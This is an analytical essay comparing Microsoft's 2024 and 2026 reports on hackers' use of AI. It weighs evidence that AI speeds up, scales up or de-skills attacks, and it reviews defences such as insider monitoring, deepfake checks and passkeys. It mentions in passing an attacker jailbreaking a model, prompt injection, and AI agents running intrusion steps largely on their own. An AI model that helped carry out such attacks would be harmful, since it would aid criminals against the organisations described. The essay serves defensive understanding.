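If Microsoft finds one of these groups using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access. If the group is using another company's AI, Microsoft will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data so it can check the finding and apply its own rules. Microsoft also promised to exchange information regularly with others and to tell the public, "as appropriate", what it had found and done.

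The promise to notify other companies became more important as attackers spread their work across several models, but outsiders can't easily check whether Microsoft keeps it. In March 2026 Microsoft didn't say whose model Coral Sleet had jailbroken or whether that company knew, though it may well have told the company privately. It also didn't say who made most of the models behind EvilTokens.

### The two reports side by side

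| | February 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups named | Five: one Russian, one Iranian, one North Korean, two Chinese | Four, all North Korean |
| Source of evidence | OpenAI accounts linked to known attackers' infrastructure | Microsoft's wider observation of attackers, some work with OpenAI, and public reports |
| Stages covered | Mostly research, scripting and phishing, with a few requests about what to do after a break-in | Every stage from reconnaissance to extortion |
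| Role given to AI | A productivity tool that attackers were trying out | A "force multiplier" built into their daily work |
| Strength of the claims | Cautious throughout | Firm about text, code and media, cautious about agents and malware that calls a model |
| Countermeasures | Closing accounts and sharing information between AI companies, plus basic security advice | Mostly advice and products for organisations that might be attacked, plus action against fraudulent workers' accounts |

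In 2024 Microsoft attributed nearly every use of AI it described in detail to a named group. In 2026 it covered far more uses but often named no group. Its later claims were broader and firmer, but harder for readers to check.

Responsibility for the main countermeasure also shifted from the AI company to the victim. Closing accounts was a natural response in 2024, when the evidence consisted of accounts, but it achieves less against attackers who can switch to another provider or run an open model themselves.

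### What was new in 2026

The March 2026 report covers large-scale persona fraud, which the February 2024 findings did not. Microsoft had been tracking North Korea's remote workers for years but left them out in 2024, perhaps because it had not yet seen them use language models or because they did not fit a report about accounts at OpenAI. But *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, a companion issue on AI and security that Microsoft published the same day as the 2024 findings, already warned that three seconds of someone's speech were enough to train a model to sound like them. It also predicted more sophisticated deepfakes and voice cloning. Two years later, Microsoft reported that attackers were using both.

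The use of AI for malware changed more. In 2024 the groups wanted short scripts and help with errors. Microsoft singled out only one request for apparently malicious code, and it was refused. In 2026 Coral Sleet was using AI to generate and rewrite parts of working malware. Better coding models probably explain much of this change, though the two reports cover different groups with different needs.

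Of the techniques in the March 2026 report, malware that calls an AI model while it runs is the most likely to be new. Google Threat Intelligence Group first found examples in June 2025, more than a year after the February 2024 report. Microsoft's March 2026 report relied on public reporting for its account of such malware and described no case of its own. It also discussed AI agents, which the earlier report did not.

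Attackers were already seeking AI help for the steps after a break-in by the time of the 2024 report. Charcoal Typhoon had asked about deeper access to systems, Crimson Sandstorm about avoiding detection on a compromised machine, and Salmon Typhoon about hiding programs. The 2024 report has no separate heading for this use, although the 2026 report covers it at length. Prompt injection wasn't new in 2026 either, since Microsoft had mentioned it in 2024.

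### What stayed the same

In both reports, people choose the targets and AI helps them with familiar work. In 2024, people were clearly in control because someone had to read a chatbot's answer and decide what to do with it, so Microsoft didn't need to say so. In 2026, Microsoft stated repeatedly that people remained in control, which suggests that readers could no longer take it for granted.

Microsoft has maintained its finding about new methods for longer. It found no particularly novel techniques in 2024, and in March 2026 it found little that was fundamentally new in what attackers did after a break-in. In October 2026, Coker reports, Microsoft still said in its annual survey that none of the developments it described were new attack methods. But it also said that sophisticated attackers' campaigns now needed only limited intervention from their operators after a break-in.

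Microsoft could truthfully keep reporting no new methods even if attacks became much more frequent and much harder to stop. If phishing counts as the method, no phishing email that an AI writes will be a new one, however many people it deceives. The same is true of stealing passwords or moving between servers. In the October survey, Microsoft called the increase in the speed and scale of attacks an immediate problem for defenders.

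### Why two reports don't show a trend

Counts from the February 2024 and March 2026 findings are a poor measure of how attackers' use of AI changed, because Microsoft collected and selected its evidence differently each time. The number of named groups fell from five to four, while the number of uses was much larger in 2026.

The wholesaler's gang could have used AI in exactly the same way in both years and still appeared only in the 2026 report. The 2024 report could have included it only if it had used OpenAI's service from infrastructure that Microsoft knew. In 2026, an analyst could also have noticed conversational comments in its malware or found its CVs in an exposed folder. The gang would then seem to have taken up AI between the two reports, even though only the chance of discovery had changed.

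The opposite error is also possible. If the gang had moved from ChatGPT to an open model on its own server, it would have looked to OpenAI as if the gang had stopped using AI. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a partial move of this kind, in which the operators of a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said that because attackers used several models, investigators got "just a glimpse" of how they used any one of them.

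Measuring a trend would require counting the same thing in the same way several times. Microsoft came closer to this in its October 2025 annual report. According to NDTV's *Microsoft Warns Russia, China And Iran Using AI As Cyber Weapon* (2025), the company identified more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online. This was more than twice the number from July 2024 and more than ten times the number from 2023. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures cover propaganda and deception, so they don't show how quickly the use of AI in break-ins grew.

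### The missing Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups

Microsoft probably chose its March 2026 examples because its analysts specialize in North Korea, and the choice doesn't mean that the other countries' hackers had stopped using AI. Five months earlier, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported that states' use of AI in influence operations had increased over the previous six months.

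OpenAI closed Forest Blizzard's accounts in February 2024, which may have inconvenienced the group but didn't keep it from using language models. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found it using the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from a model on another company's hosting service, so a search of OpenAI's accounts alone would not have shown this use.

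The best evidence on China and Iran comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report, published three weeks before Microsoft's. According to the report, the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets. Another Chinese group, APT41, pasted the instructions for open-source tools into Gemini and asked for explanations and examples. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond.

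Microsoft did not list any of these names as equivalents for Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon. The evidence therefore shows that hackers from the same countries were still using AI, but it does not show what those three groups were doing.

Attackers continued to use AI after March. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to help develop software for managing a network that probably hid where its attacks came from. Google also described malware linked to suspected Russian attackers that contained large amounts of harmless filler code written by AI. One program, LONGSTREAM, had 32 separate pieces of code that checked whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

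### "Just at the start of it"

On the podcast, DeGrippo asked Schlomer whether what he had seen in the past two months was materially different from what he had seen two years earlier. "I think we're just at the start of it," he said, adding that if she asked again in six months he would say "absolutely". The two reports were also published almost exactly two years apart.

His answer is more cautious than Microsoft's report, which describes AI as already part of attackers' daily work. It also fits poorly with his earlier remark that North Korean groups were "pretty far beyond an experiment". Perhaps he meant that the groups were using AI seriously but that it hadn't yet changed the attacks much. Vlad H. was more worried and said models had become almost autonomous within the previous three months.

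Vlad H. also wondered whether experienced malware authors would be slower to adopt AI because they were proud of skills that took years to learn. The 2024 report gives some reason to doubt this, at least for established groups as a whole. Salmon Typhoon had been operating for more than a decade, with some quiet periods, and was trying out language models throughout 2023.

The six months Schlomer spoke of ended in September 2026, the month Storm-0940 began using AI agents against hundreds of organisations. However, he was talking about North Korean hackers, and Storm-0940 is Chinese.

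## Whether AI makes attacks faster, more numerous and easier

In March 2026, Microsoft claimed that AI lets attackers work faster, attack on a larger scale and manage with less skill. The company's two reports can't show how much AI has changed attackers' work. Any of the three claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

To show that AI makes attacks faster, researchers have to time a stage of an attack with AI and compare it with the same stage without AI. To show that AI makes attacks more numerous, they have to count attacks or victims per operator, because a gang could also double its attacks by doubling its staff. Whether AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks is the hardest to test, because a beginner who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it. The evidence has to show success by people who would otherwise have failed.

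Researchers call this effect "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Attributing the change to AI access is the difficult part.

Microsoft didn't measure whether AI makes attacks faster, more numerous or easier in its March 2026 report. It gave no times for any stage of an attack and no number of attacks per operator, and it didn't compare attackers who used AI with those who didn't.

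### Why a faster stage may not mean a faster attack

Suppose the gang's attack on the veterinary wholesaler takes ten days, or 240 hours, and AI makes the research and writing ten times faster but changes nothing else.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the company, writing the lure and payload | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Waiting for the finance manager to open the attachment | 72 hours | 72 hours |
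| Searching the network and copying files | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Negotiating the ransom | 132 hours | 132 hours |
| Total | 240 hours | 222 hours |

The attack gets only 7.5% shorter. Even if AI did the research and writing instantly, the attack would still take 220 hours, because the gang spends most of its time waiting for people at the wholesaler to act.

The same saving has a much larger effect on the number of attacks. If the negotiation involves only four hours of actual work, the whole attack takes 40 hours of the gang's labour without AI and 22 hours with it. With the time it saves, the gang could attack nearly twice as many companies.

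The attack's total length also obscures changes in the hours that matter most to the wholesaler. If AI cut the search of the network from 16 hours to 30 minutes too, the attack would still last more than eight days, but the wholesaler would have only half an hour to notice the intruder before the files were gone. It is therefore not very informative to say that AI has made "attacks" faster without specifying the stage.

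### From days to minutes, or seconds

In the opening statement of its annual Digital Defense Report of October 2026, Microsoft says AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes", which could include defenders' work as well as attackers'. Coker reports more narrowly that attackers find passwords, move between machines and take data in minutes instead of days. On the same day, Microsoft wrote in an online summary that AI was compressing parts of the attack chain "from days to seconds".

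These phrases may describe different steps, but going from minutes to seconds is a large change to make in a summary. To check either phrase, a reader would need to know which step Microsoft timed, in how many attacks, and how it knew AI was responsible.

Some of the times in Microsoft's November digest of the report have no clear connection to AI. The median time between the start of a container, a packaged program running in the cloud, and the first attempt to exploit it was 5.3 hours. Attackers have long used automatic scanners to find new systems, so AI may not have played any part. The digest also mentions that Storm-1175, a ransomware group, went from breaking in to deploying ransomware in as little as 24 hours, but that speed alone isn't evidence that AI made the attack fast.

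Microsoft had put less emphasis on speed in April, when it wrote that speed mattered but wasn't the most important change it was seeing. It also wrote that attackers' objectives hadn't changed.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has something closer to a proper measurement. The security company tracks breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the period between an attacker's initial access and their move to another system. These are its averages for criminal intrusions:

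| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike calls the last change a 65% increase in speed, which is the same thing as a 40% reduction in time.

Breakout times began falling before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain the whole decline. The fall in 2025 was the steepest, and AI may well have contributed to it. But CrowdStrike also found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. An attacker who signs in with a real password and uses the victim's own administrative tools has less to install and repair, so this change could also have shortened breakout times.

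For example, in the foreword to CrowdStrike's report, the company's chief executive credits AI with shortening the time from initial access to impact, and soon afterwards mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. The report's later account of that intrusion describes no use of AI. The attackers were CHATTY SPIDER, a group that telephones employees. They persuaded someone at an American law firm to give them remote access, then tried an ordinary file-transfer program, and switched to Google Drive when a firewall blocked it.

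The better evidence on speed comes from single steps in attacks that an AI agent probably ran, such as when JADEPUFFER fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. It is far less clear how much such fixes have shortened the average attack.

### What CrowdStrike counted

CrowdStrike also published the best-known figure on scale. It reported 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024.

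The figure counts all attacks by groups that use AI, including any in which they didn't use it. If the wholesaler's gang carried out ten attacks in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and used a chatbot to translate one email, it would count as a group that uses AI and whose attacks rose 90%. But CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in the headline of its 24 February press release that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged 89%. That sounds like a count of attacks that used AI, which would be much more informative.

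A comparison with groups that don't use AI would help most. If their attacks rose by 80%, AI would explain little of the increase. If their attacks didn't rise, AI would be a much better explanation, though perhaps not the only one, because a group that is already growing may also be more willing to try new tools.

The ransomware gang PUNK SPIDER shows how hard it is to tell whether AI use increases the number of attacks. CrowdStrike saw it carry out 198 intrusions in 2025, 134% more than in 2024. The gang used scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup databases, and probably used scripts written by DeepSeek to shut down databases and destroy forensic evidence. These tasks come late in an intrusion and don't find new victims. The scripts may have saved enough labour for the gang to take on more victims, as in the example of the wholesaler, but the gang may instead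 have recruited more people.

Figures per operator are rare. Hutchins's records of HexagonalRodent, the North Korean group that may be related to Coral Sleet, include 2,726 infected computers and 31 operator codes, or about 88 computers per code. EvilTokens had about 12 compromised inboxes for each of its roughly 1,000 customers. There are no earlier figures to compare with either number, so they can't show an increase.

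Attacks run mostly by AI can't explain much of the growth up to the middle of 2026. In the November digest, Microsoft says that the volume of such activity remains low and that people still meaningfully direct most of the complex intrusions it observes. The Digital Defense Report mainly covers the year to June 2026, before Storm-0940 used agents against hundreds of organisations. That campaign is the strongest single piece of evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks, although nobody outside the group knows how many people were involved.

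### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the most informative real case on attackers' skill, a campaign that ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's analysts rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium.

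A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker looked for firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The victims required only a password to log in, and Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the FortiGate software.

Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker used scripts written with AI's help to decode and sort this information, then connected to victims' internal networks. At several organisations, the attacker took over the system that manages user accounts and copied its complete database of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, possibly to prepare for a ransomware attack.

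The attacker used at least two commercial AI models. One wrote tools and produced detailed attack plans, with estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to work. The other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

Amazon knows this because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Its analysts found the usual signs of AI in the code, such as comments that only repeat a function's name, and they also had the AI-generated plans and the attacker's own notes.

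These notes record many failures. The attacker tried to exploit several known flaws and usually found that the victim had installed the fix, closed the relevant connection or used a version without the flaw. According to Amazon, the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an attack had failed or improvise when the plan didn't work. The notes describe one victim's important systems as "well-protected". When attacks failed, the attacker moved on to an easier target.

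The number of firewalls is weaker evidence than it seems. Six hundred in 39 days is about 15 a day, and criminals have long been able to try common passwords on many devices. In October 2025 Microsoft wrote that automation and off-the-shelf tools had already let criminals, even those with limited technical expertise, expand their operations significantly, and that AI was adding to this trend.

The range of tools and the takeovers of internal networks are better evidence. Amazon says so much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. Someone who couldn't diagnose a failed exploit is unlikely to have written all of it alone. But they could have downloaded other people's tools, and they did rely on well-known public ones for much of the work inside the networks.

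AI therefore seems to have helped this attacker a lot against poorly protected organisations and very little against well-protected ones. This effect is narrower than turning beginners into experts, but many organisations are poorly protected and so are exposed to it.

CrowdStrike describes the same weakness among less sophisticated attackers in general, who use AI to attempt things they don't fully understand and then make mistakes because they can't recognise errors in its output. Two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that CrowdStrike traced to templates from WormGPT, an AI model without safeguards. Such flaws are serious because ransomware depends on locking files in a way that only the criminal can undo. CrowdStrike thinks groups with moderate resources benefit most from AI.

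### Beginners with and without AI

Nobody can rerun the firewall campaign without AI, but researchers can give AI to some people and withhold it from others.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned such an experiment from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants, who were meant to represent attackers less skilled than expert researchers, worked on a set of cybersecurity challenges. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Even with AI tools, participants generally struggled and almost never solved the more difficult challenges.

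AI may still have helped. If a trial of this size had two equal groups and 30% of the people without AI solved a particular challenge, about 45% of the people with AI would have to solve it for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial could easily miss a smaller but still useful advantage. The failures on the difficult challenges are more informative, because if AI had made those possible for beginners, some of them should have succeeded.

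The result also became outdated quickly. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 25 June 2026), compared AI agents with humans. It concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

The two RAND studies are consistent with each other if the main obstacle was the beginners' lack of skill. Someone who asks a chatbot for help has to describe the problem, understand the answer and notice when it is wrong. An agent does these things itself, so the beginner's lack of skill matters less. However, the follow-up compared agents with humans instead of giving agents to half of a group of beginners, so it is less direct evidence about what beginners would do with them.

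*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with agents, but less skilled teams did worse with them. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Inexperienced teams might also have lost time learning to use an agent, which would matter less over several months.

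*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on similar exercises. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The study describes how a beginner might work with an agent, but with only one student and no comparison group, it can't show whether the agent helped.

The most capable agents may need very little help from the person using them. Microsoft's November digest says that two AI models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in its own simulation, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft adds that its test had no defenders, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. It also estimates that open-weight models, which attackers can run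 themselves, are about seven months behind closed ones at this kind of task.

On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Schlomer expected AI to even out the differences between North Korea's more and less capable groups. The trial and the competition suggest that the chatbots of 2025 did little to even out such differences, and that even agents did little when inexperienced teams used them. RAND's follow-up makes his prediction look much more plausible for the agents of 2026.

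### The attacks compared

Few of the real attacks provide good evidence for more than one of the three claims.

| Case | Faster? | More attacks or victims per operator? | Possible with less skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper Sleet's job applications | Probably, for personas and CVs | No count before and after AI | Some workers took jobs in unfamiliar trades, but nobody assessed their work |
| Coral Sleet's malware | Analysts saw faster changes and inferred that AI was the cause | Analysts saw more activity, but published no count per operator | Not shown |
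| VoidLink | A working program in about a week | One developer did what looked like a team's work | No, the developer was an expert |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | No times for comparison | At least 17 victims for one criminal | Not shown |
| EvilTokens | Microsoft says AI cut the reading of inboxes from days or weeks to minutes | About 12 inboxes per customer, with no earlier figure | Plausible, since customers rented ready-made tools |
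| Internet service provider | Very fast, though a prepared team might match it | One known victim | Not shown |
| JADEPUFFER | Repairs too fast for most people | Few known victims | The operator looked unskilled, and the first extortion attempt was botched |
| Storm-0940 | Privileged access in under three hours in multiple attacks | Hundreds of organisations, by an unknown number of people | No, the group was already established |
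| FortiGate firewalls | No times for comparison | More than 600 devices for one person or a small group | Yes, but mainly against weak defences |

The evidence is strongest that AI makes attacks faster, at least for individual steps. Some evidence suggests that AI also makes attacks more numerous, but it nearly always lacks a comparison with the period before attackers used AI. Only one strong real case supports the claim that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, and that attacker failed whenever the work became difficult.

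### Reasons to doubt the evidence

Security companies choose which cases to publish, and they have little reason to write about a criminal who asked a chatbot for help and got none. This probably makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is. Published cases may also miss the attackers AI helps most. Amazon could study the firewall attacker so closely because the attacker was careless, and a skilled attacker who uses AI well may leave no evidence.

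The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. Criminals could rent phishing kits, buy stolen passwords and download attack tools before they had language models. In the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft says these markets have lowered the barriers to entry and that AI is likely to strengthen that trend. If so, some of what people attribute to AI would have happened anyway.

In several cases investigators also inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. If they inferred it from speed, it is circular to then explain the speed by AI, unless there is separate evidence that the attacker used AI, such as exposed prompts or an AI company's records.

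Most of the companies making these claims sell protection against the attacks they describe. Amazon, like Microsoft, recommends several of its own services. CrowdStrike writes in its foreword that security now requires a single platform that works at the attacker's speed, and it sells such a platform. This commercial interest can distort the picture even when every figure is accurate, for example if a company leads with the 27-second breakout and puts the average further down.

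This interest is a good reason to distrust the companies' headlines and forecasts, but it doesn't explain some of their findings well, and those findings deserve more trust. Microsoft reports that AI-run attacks are still few, which a company that only wanted to frighten its customers would have little reason to say. CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG, a Russian program that gets commands from a language model, was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware. Amazon says that much of the firewall campaign would have been stopped by strong passwords, a second login check and closed administration pages, none of which an organisation needs to buy from Amazon.

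Companies with different interests also report similar patterns. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published cases in 2026 of criminals using their models, though AI providers would presumably prefer not to advertise this. Google's findings on state hackers resemble Microsoft's on North Korean groups, and OpenAI and Amazon both found attackers using several models.

The reports' agreement is some evidence, but less than their number suggests. Companies share information and repeat one another's cases, so a reader who counts reports may count the same attack more than once. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report cites Anthropic's espionage case and Sysdig's JADEPUFFER as milestones, and CrowdStrike also cites operations that used Claude Code. LAMEHUG matches Google's description of PROMPTSTEAL, including the model and the hosting service.

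The dated records are harder to dismiss, because any sales motive is irrelevant to whether a login failed and then worked 31 seconds later. Sysdig captured JADEPUFFER's commands, Microsoft had logs of the deletions in Azure, and Amazon had the firewall attacker's own files. But these records don't show how the same attack would have gone without AI, so the controlled trials matter even though their challenges are less realistic.

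### How the press reported the March claims

The first news reports stayed fairly close to Microsoft's wording. On 7 March, the day after Microsoft published its report, Abrams (2026) covered it for the technology site BleepingComputer in *Microsoft: Hackers abusing AI at every stage of cyberattacks*. He reported Microsoft's view that attackers were using AI to accelerate attacks, increase their scale and lower technical barriers. The copy of the story on Fixed Intel, a site that republishes security news, also includes Microsoft's statement that people keep control of objectives, targeting and deployment.

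Abrams extended "lower technical barriers" to "all aspects of a cyberattack". Microsoft discussed every stage, but gave no evidence that AI lowers the skill required at each one.

In April, Fox News' *AI now powering cyberattacks, Microsoft warns* stated that tasks that once took hours or days "may now take minutes". The March report contains no such comparison. Microsoft wrote something similar in a different report, but not until October, half a year later.

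Fox News also described Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet as being among "the most advanced cyber groups". Microsoft's analysts gave nearly the opposite impression on the podcast, contrasting the scrappy early adopters with more established groups. The mistake would lead readers to conclude that AI had attracted the best hackers first, and they might miss the more worrying possibility that it helps less skilled ones catch up.

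The article is accurate on other points, including that people still control targets and strategy and that AI mainly assists them for now. Its practical advice is mostly sensible, although it repeatedly refers readers to the columnist's own website for recommended antivirus programs, password managers and data-removal services.

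## What Microsoft advises defenders to do

Microsoft's March 2026 report ends with advice on keeping track of a company's own AI tools, dealing with false hires, and resisting phishing. It gives no separate advice on attacks run by AI agents, presumably because Microsoft had not yet seen many. Companies that use other vendors' security products have to work out the general measure behind each Microsoft product the report names.

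| Problem | General measure | Microsoft products named |
|---|---|---|
| False hires | Watch for odd sign-ins and misuse of legitimate access | Purview Insider Risk Management, Entra ID Protection |
| Phishing | Filter email, require a second login check, train staff | Defender for Office 365, Exchange Online Protection |
| New malware | Use antivirus software that updates from the cloud | Defender Antivirus |
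| Prompt injection | Check text for hostile instructions before a model processes it | Prompt Shields |
| Untracked AI tools | Keep an inventory of AI tools and agents | Security Dashboard for AI, Agent 365 |

Microsoft offers almost no evidence in the report of how well these products work, beyond a remark that its cloud-based protection blocks most new malware variants. There is more evidence for some of the general measures.

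### Checking a new colleague

Microsoft recommends treating a false hire as an insider risk, a danger from someone with legitimate access. A company's defences are mostly meant to keep out people without an account, but the wholesaler gave its new developer an account.

Microsoft refers readers to its June 2025 post on Jasper Sleet for the hiring checks. It advises employers to confirm that an applicant has a residential address and a real phone number, not one from an internet calling service, and that no other applicant uses the same number. It also advises them to speak to references by phone or video, see the applicant on camera several times, and ask the applicant to hold an identity document up to the camera. Microsoft also suggests asking for notarised proof of identity and taking extra care with workers from staffing companies, which it considers the easiest way in.

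Microsoft also tells employers to look for inconsistent names and dates in CVs, but a language model can easily remove these. AI helps less with the physical checks, which require someone to answer the door or visit a notary. The workers can pay helpers to do some of this, so the physical checks make a false identity more expensive but don't rule it out. Microsoft doesn't report how many false applicants the checks have caught.

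After hiring, the employer should watch for impossible travel, unusual working hours, and a remote-access program that appears on the laptop as soon as it arrives, especially alongside a service that hides the user's location. In its November digest, Microsoft calls an unapproved remote-access tool one of the most reliable signs of a human-run intrusion already under way. But a ban on unapproved software doesn't cover hardware. In one case Microsoft investigated, someone linked to Jasper Sleet connected through a PiKVM, one of the relay devices such workers use, and secretly took data. The device got around the security software because it works from outside the computer.

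### How weak signals add up

Microsoft's machine-learning system combines many such signs, none of them conclusive, to choose which accounts its analysts check. If the analysts confirm the suspicion, Microsoft warns the customer.

Combining signs reduces false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 10,000 remote workers are false hires. Impossible travel appears in the records of 80% of the false hires and 2% of the honest workers, perhaps because they use a location-hiding service. An alarm based on that sign alone would flag 8 false hires and about 200 honest workers. If a second sign has the same error rates and is independent of the first, about 6 false hires and 4 honest workers would show both. Analysts can properly investigate those 10 people, but they probably couldn't do the same for all 208.

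Real signs overlap more than this because one location-hiding service can set off several at once, so the human check still matters. Microsoft doesn't give the system's error rate, and it warns that someone who matches the signs may not be North Korean.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from the detection effort that protected more than 40 organisations. Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025), in *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign*, report that a single device kept completing the second login check for several supposedly different employees of the same company. A hiring manager could not have seen this. The customers disabled the contractors' accounts. One customer wrote that the analysts had "just signed next year's renewal", so the paper is also an advertisement, but it shows that monitoring found people whom the hiring process had missed.

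### Looking for a synthetic face

Microsoft lists several faults that may give away a deepfake during a video interview. An interviewer can provoke some of them.

| What happens in the call | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| The applicant moves quickly | The false face slips or distorts because the software loses track of the real one |
| A hand or document passes in front of the face | The software redraws the covered part badly |
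| The light changes | The face doesn't match the new lighting |
| The applicant speaks | The lips and the voice are slightly out of step |

Microsoft also mentions exaggerated expressions, duplicated or misplaced limbs, and blurring or tearing around the face, eyes, ears and glasses. Asking an applicant to hold a passport up to the camera could therefore test both the face and the document, if the passport passes in front of the face.

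Microsoft gives no figures for how often people catch deepfakes this way or wrongly accuse someone. A poor internet connection also causes blurred edges and delayed sound. The signs are faults in particular software, so better software may remove them, much as language models removed the spelling mistakes from phishing emails.

Microsoft suggests "open-source tools such as FaceForensics++" for checking account photographs. The recommendation is strange because FaceForensics++ is mainly a collection of real and manipulated videos that researchers published in 2019 to train and test detectors. A detector trained on it may do badly on images from newer software.

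In October 2026, Microsoft wrote that authentic and synthetic content were becoming harder to tell apart and that security had to move towards "explicit verification". It seems to expect less from close inspection of the content. For example, if a finance manager gets a call from someone who sounds like the managing director and wants an urgent payment, she can hang up and ring the number she already has for him. This works however good the imitation is, as long as the criminals don't control his phone.

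### Judging an email by its sender

Microsoft advises defenders to judge emails by the sender's behaviour, the servers and websites behind the message, and its context, instead of relying on language errors. For example, Microsoft's filter caught the campaign with the invisible business chart by its addressing and a known phishing domain.

Many fraudulent first messages now contain little that a filter could flag. Microsoft's November digest covers "business contact impersonation", in which a criminal poses as a familiar contact and starts a conversation. The share of first messages that explicitly asked for money or documents fell from 17% to 3%. A typical opening is "Are you at your desk?" Nobody needs AI to write that, and checking its grammar would not expose it. A filter or a careful employee can still spot that the real contact has never written from this address before.

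### What a second login check stops

In its March list, Microsoft advises defenders to require multifactor authentication on every account, from every device and location. It doesn't specify which kind, although in October 2025 it singled out phishing-resistant methods and said that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks.

That figure is easy to misread. Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft* reports another Microsoft figure, that 97% of identity attacks involve passwords. If most of those are automated guesses, a measure that stopped only guessing would still block close to 97% of identity attacks. It would protect very well against the most common attack but might fail against a criminal specifically targeting the wholesaler.

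Ordinary multifactor authentication fails against an adversary-in-the-middle attack. The victim opens a fake sign-in page, and the attackers' server passes everything she types to the real site. The fake page also relays the real site's request for a code, and she enters it. The real site then issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps a browser signed in, and the attackers keep a copy. Microsoft (2026) described a mid-April campaign of this kind that used lures about company code-of-conduct breaches. It targeted more than 35,000 users in 26 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Warns of Global Phishing Campaign Stealing Authentication Tokens* (2026).

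A passkey prevents this because the victim has nothing to type. Her phone or computer stores a private key, and the real site has the matching public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser uses that key only at the web address she created it for. A fake page has a different address, so it gets no signature to pass on, even if she is deceived. An attacker can still get in if the account also accepts a weaker sign-in method, because the fake page can request that instead.

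| Attack | One-time code or app approval | Passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed or reused password | Usually stops it | Stops it |
| Fake sign-in page that relays the login | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| Device code entered on the real sign-in page | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Session token stolen from the victim's computer | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| False hire with a real account | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

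The third row matters most here because Microsoft's clearest case of AI-written lures used device codes. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* (2026) reports more than 340 affected organisations. The victims were on Microsoft's real site, so a passkey would have worked normally and helped them approve the attackers' session. The remedy is to switch off device-code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it.

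Attackers can also add their own login method. Since May, Microsoft (2026) has tracked intrusions in which attackers used passkey-themed deception, then registered new authentication methods and downloaded files and email. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) summarises a Huntress investigation of attackers who used tokens captured after the second check to enter 97 accounts at 79 organisations. They registered at least 48 devices of their own, which a password reset doesn't remove. The wholesaler would also have to end every open session and delete any device or login method it didn't recognise.

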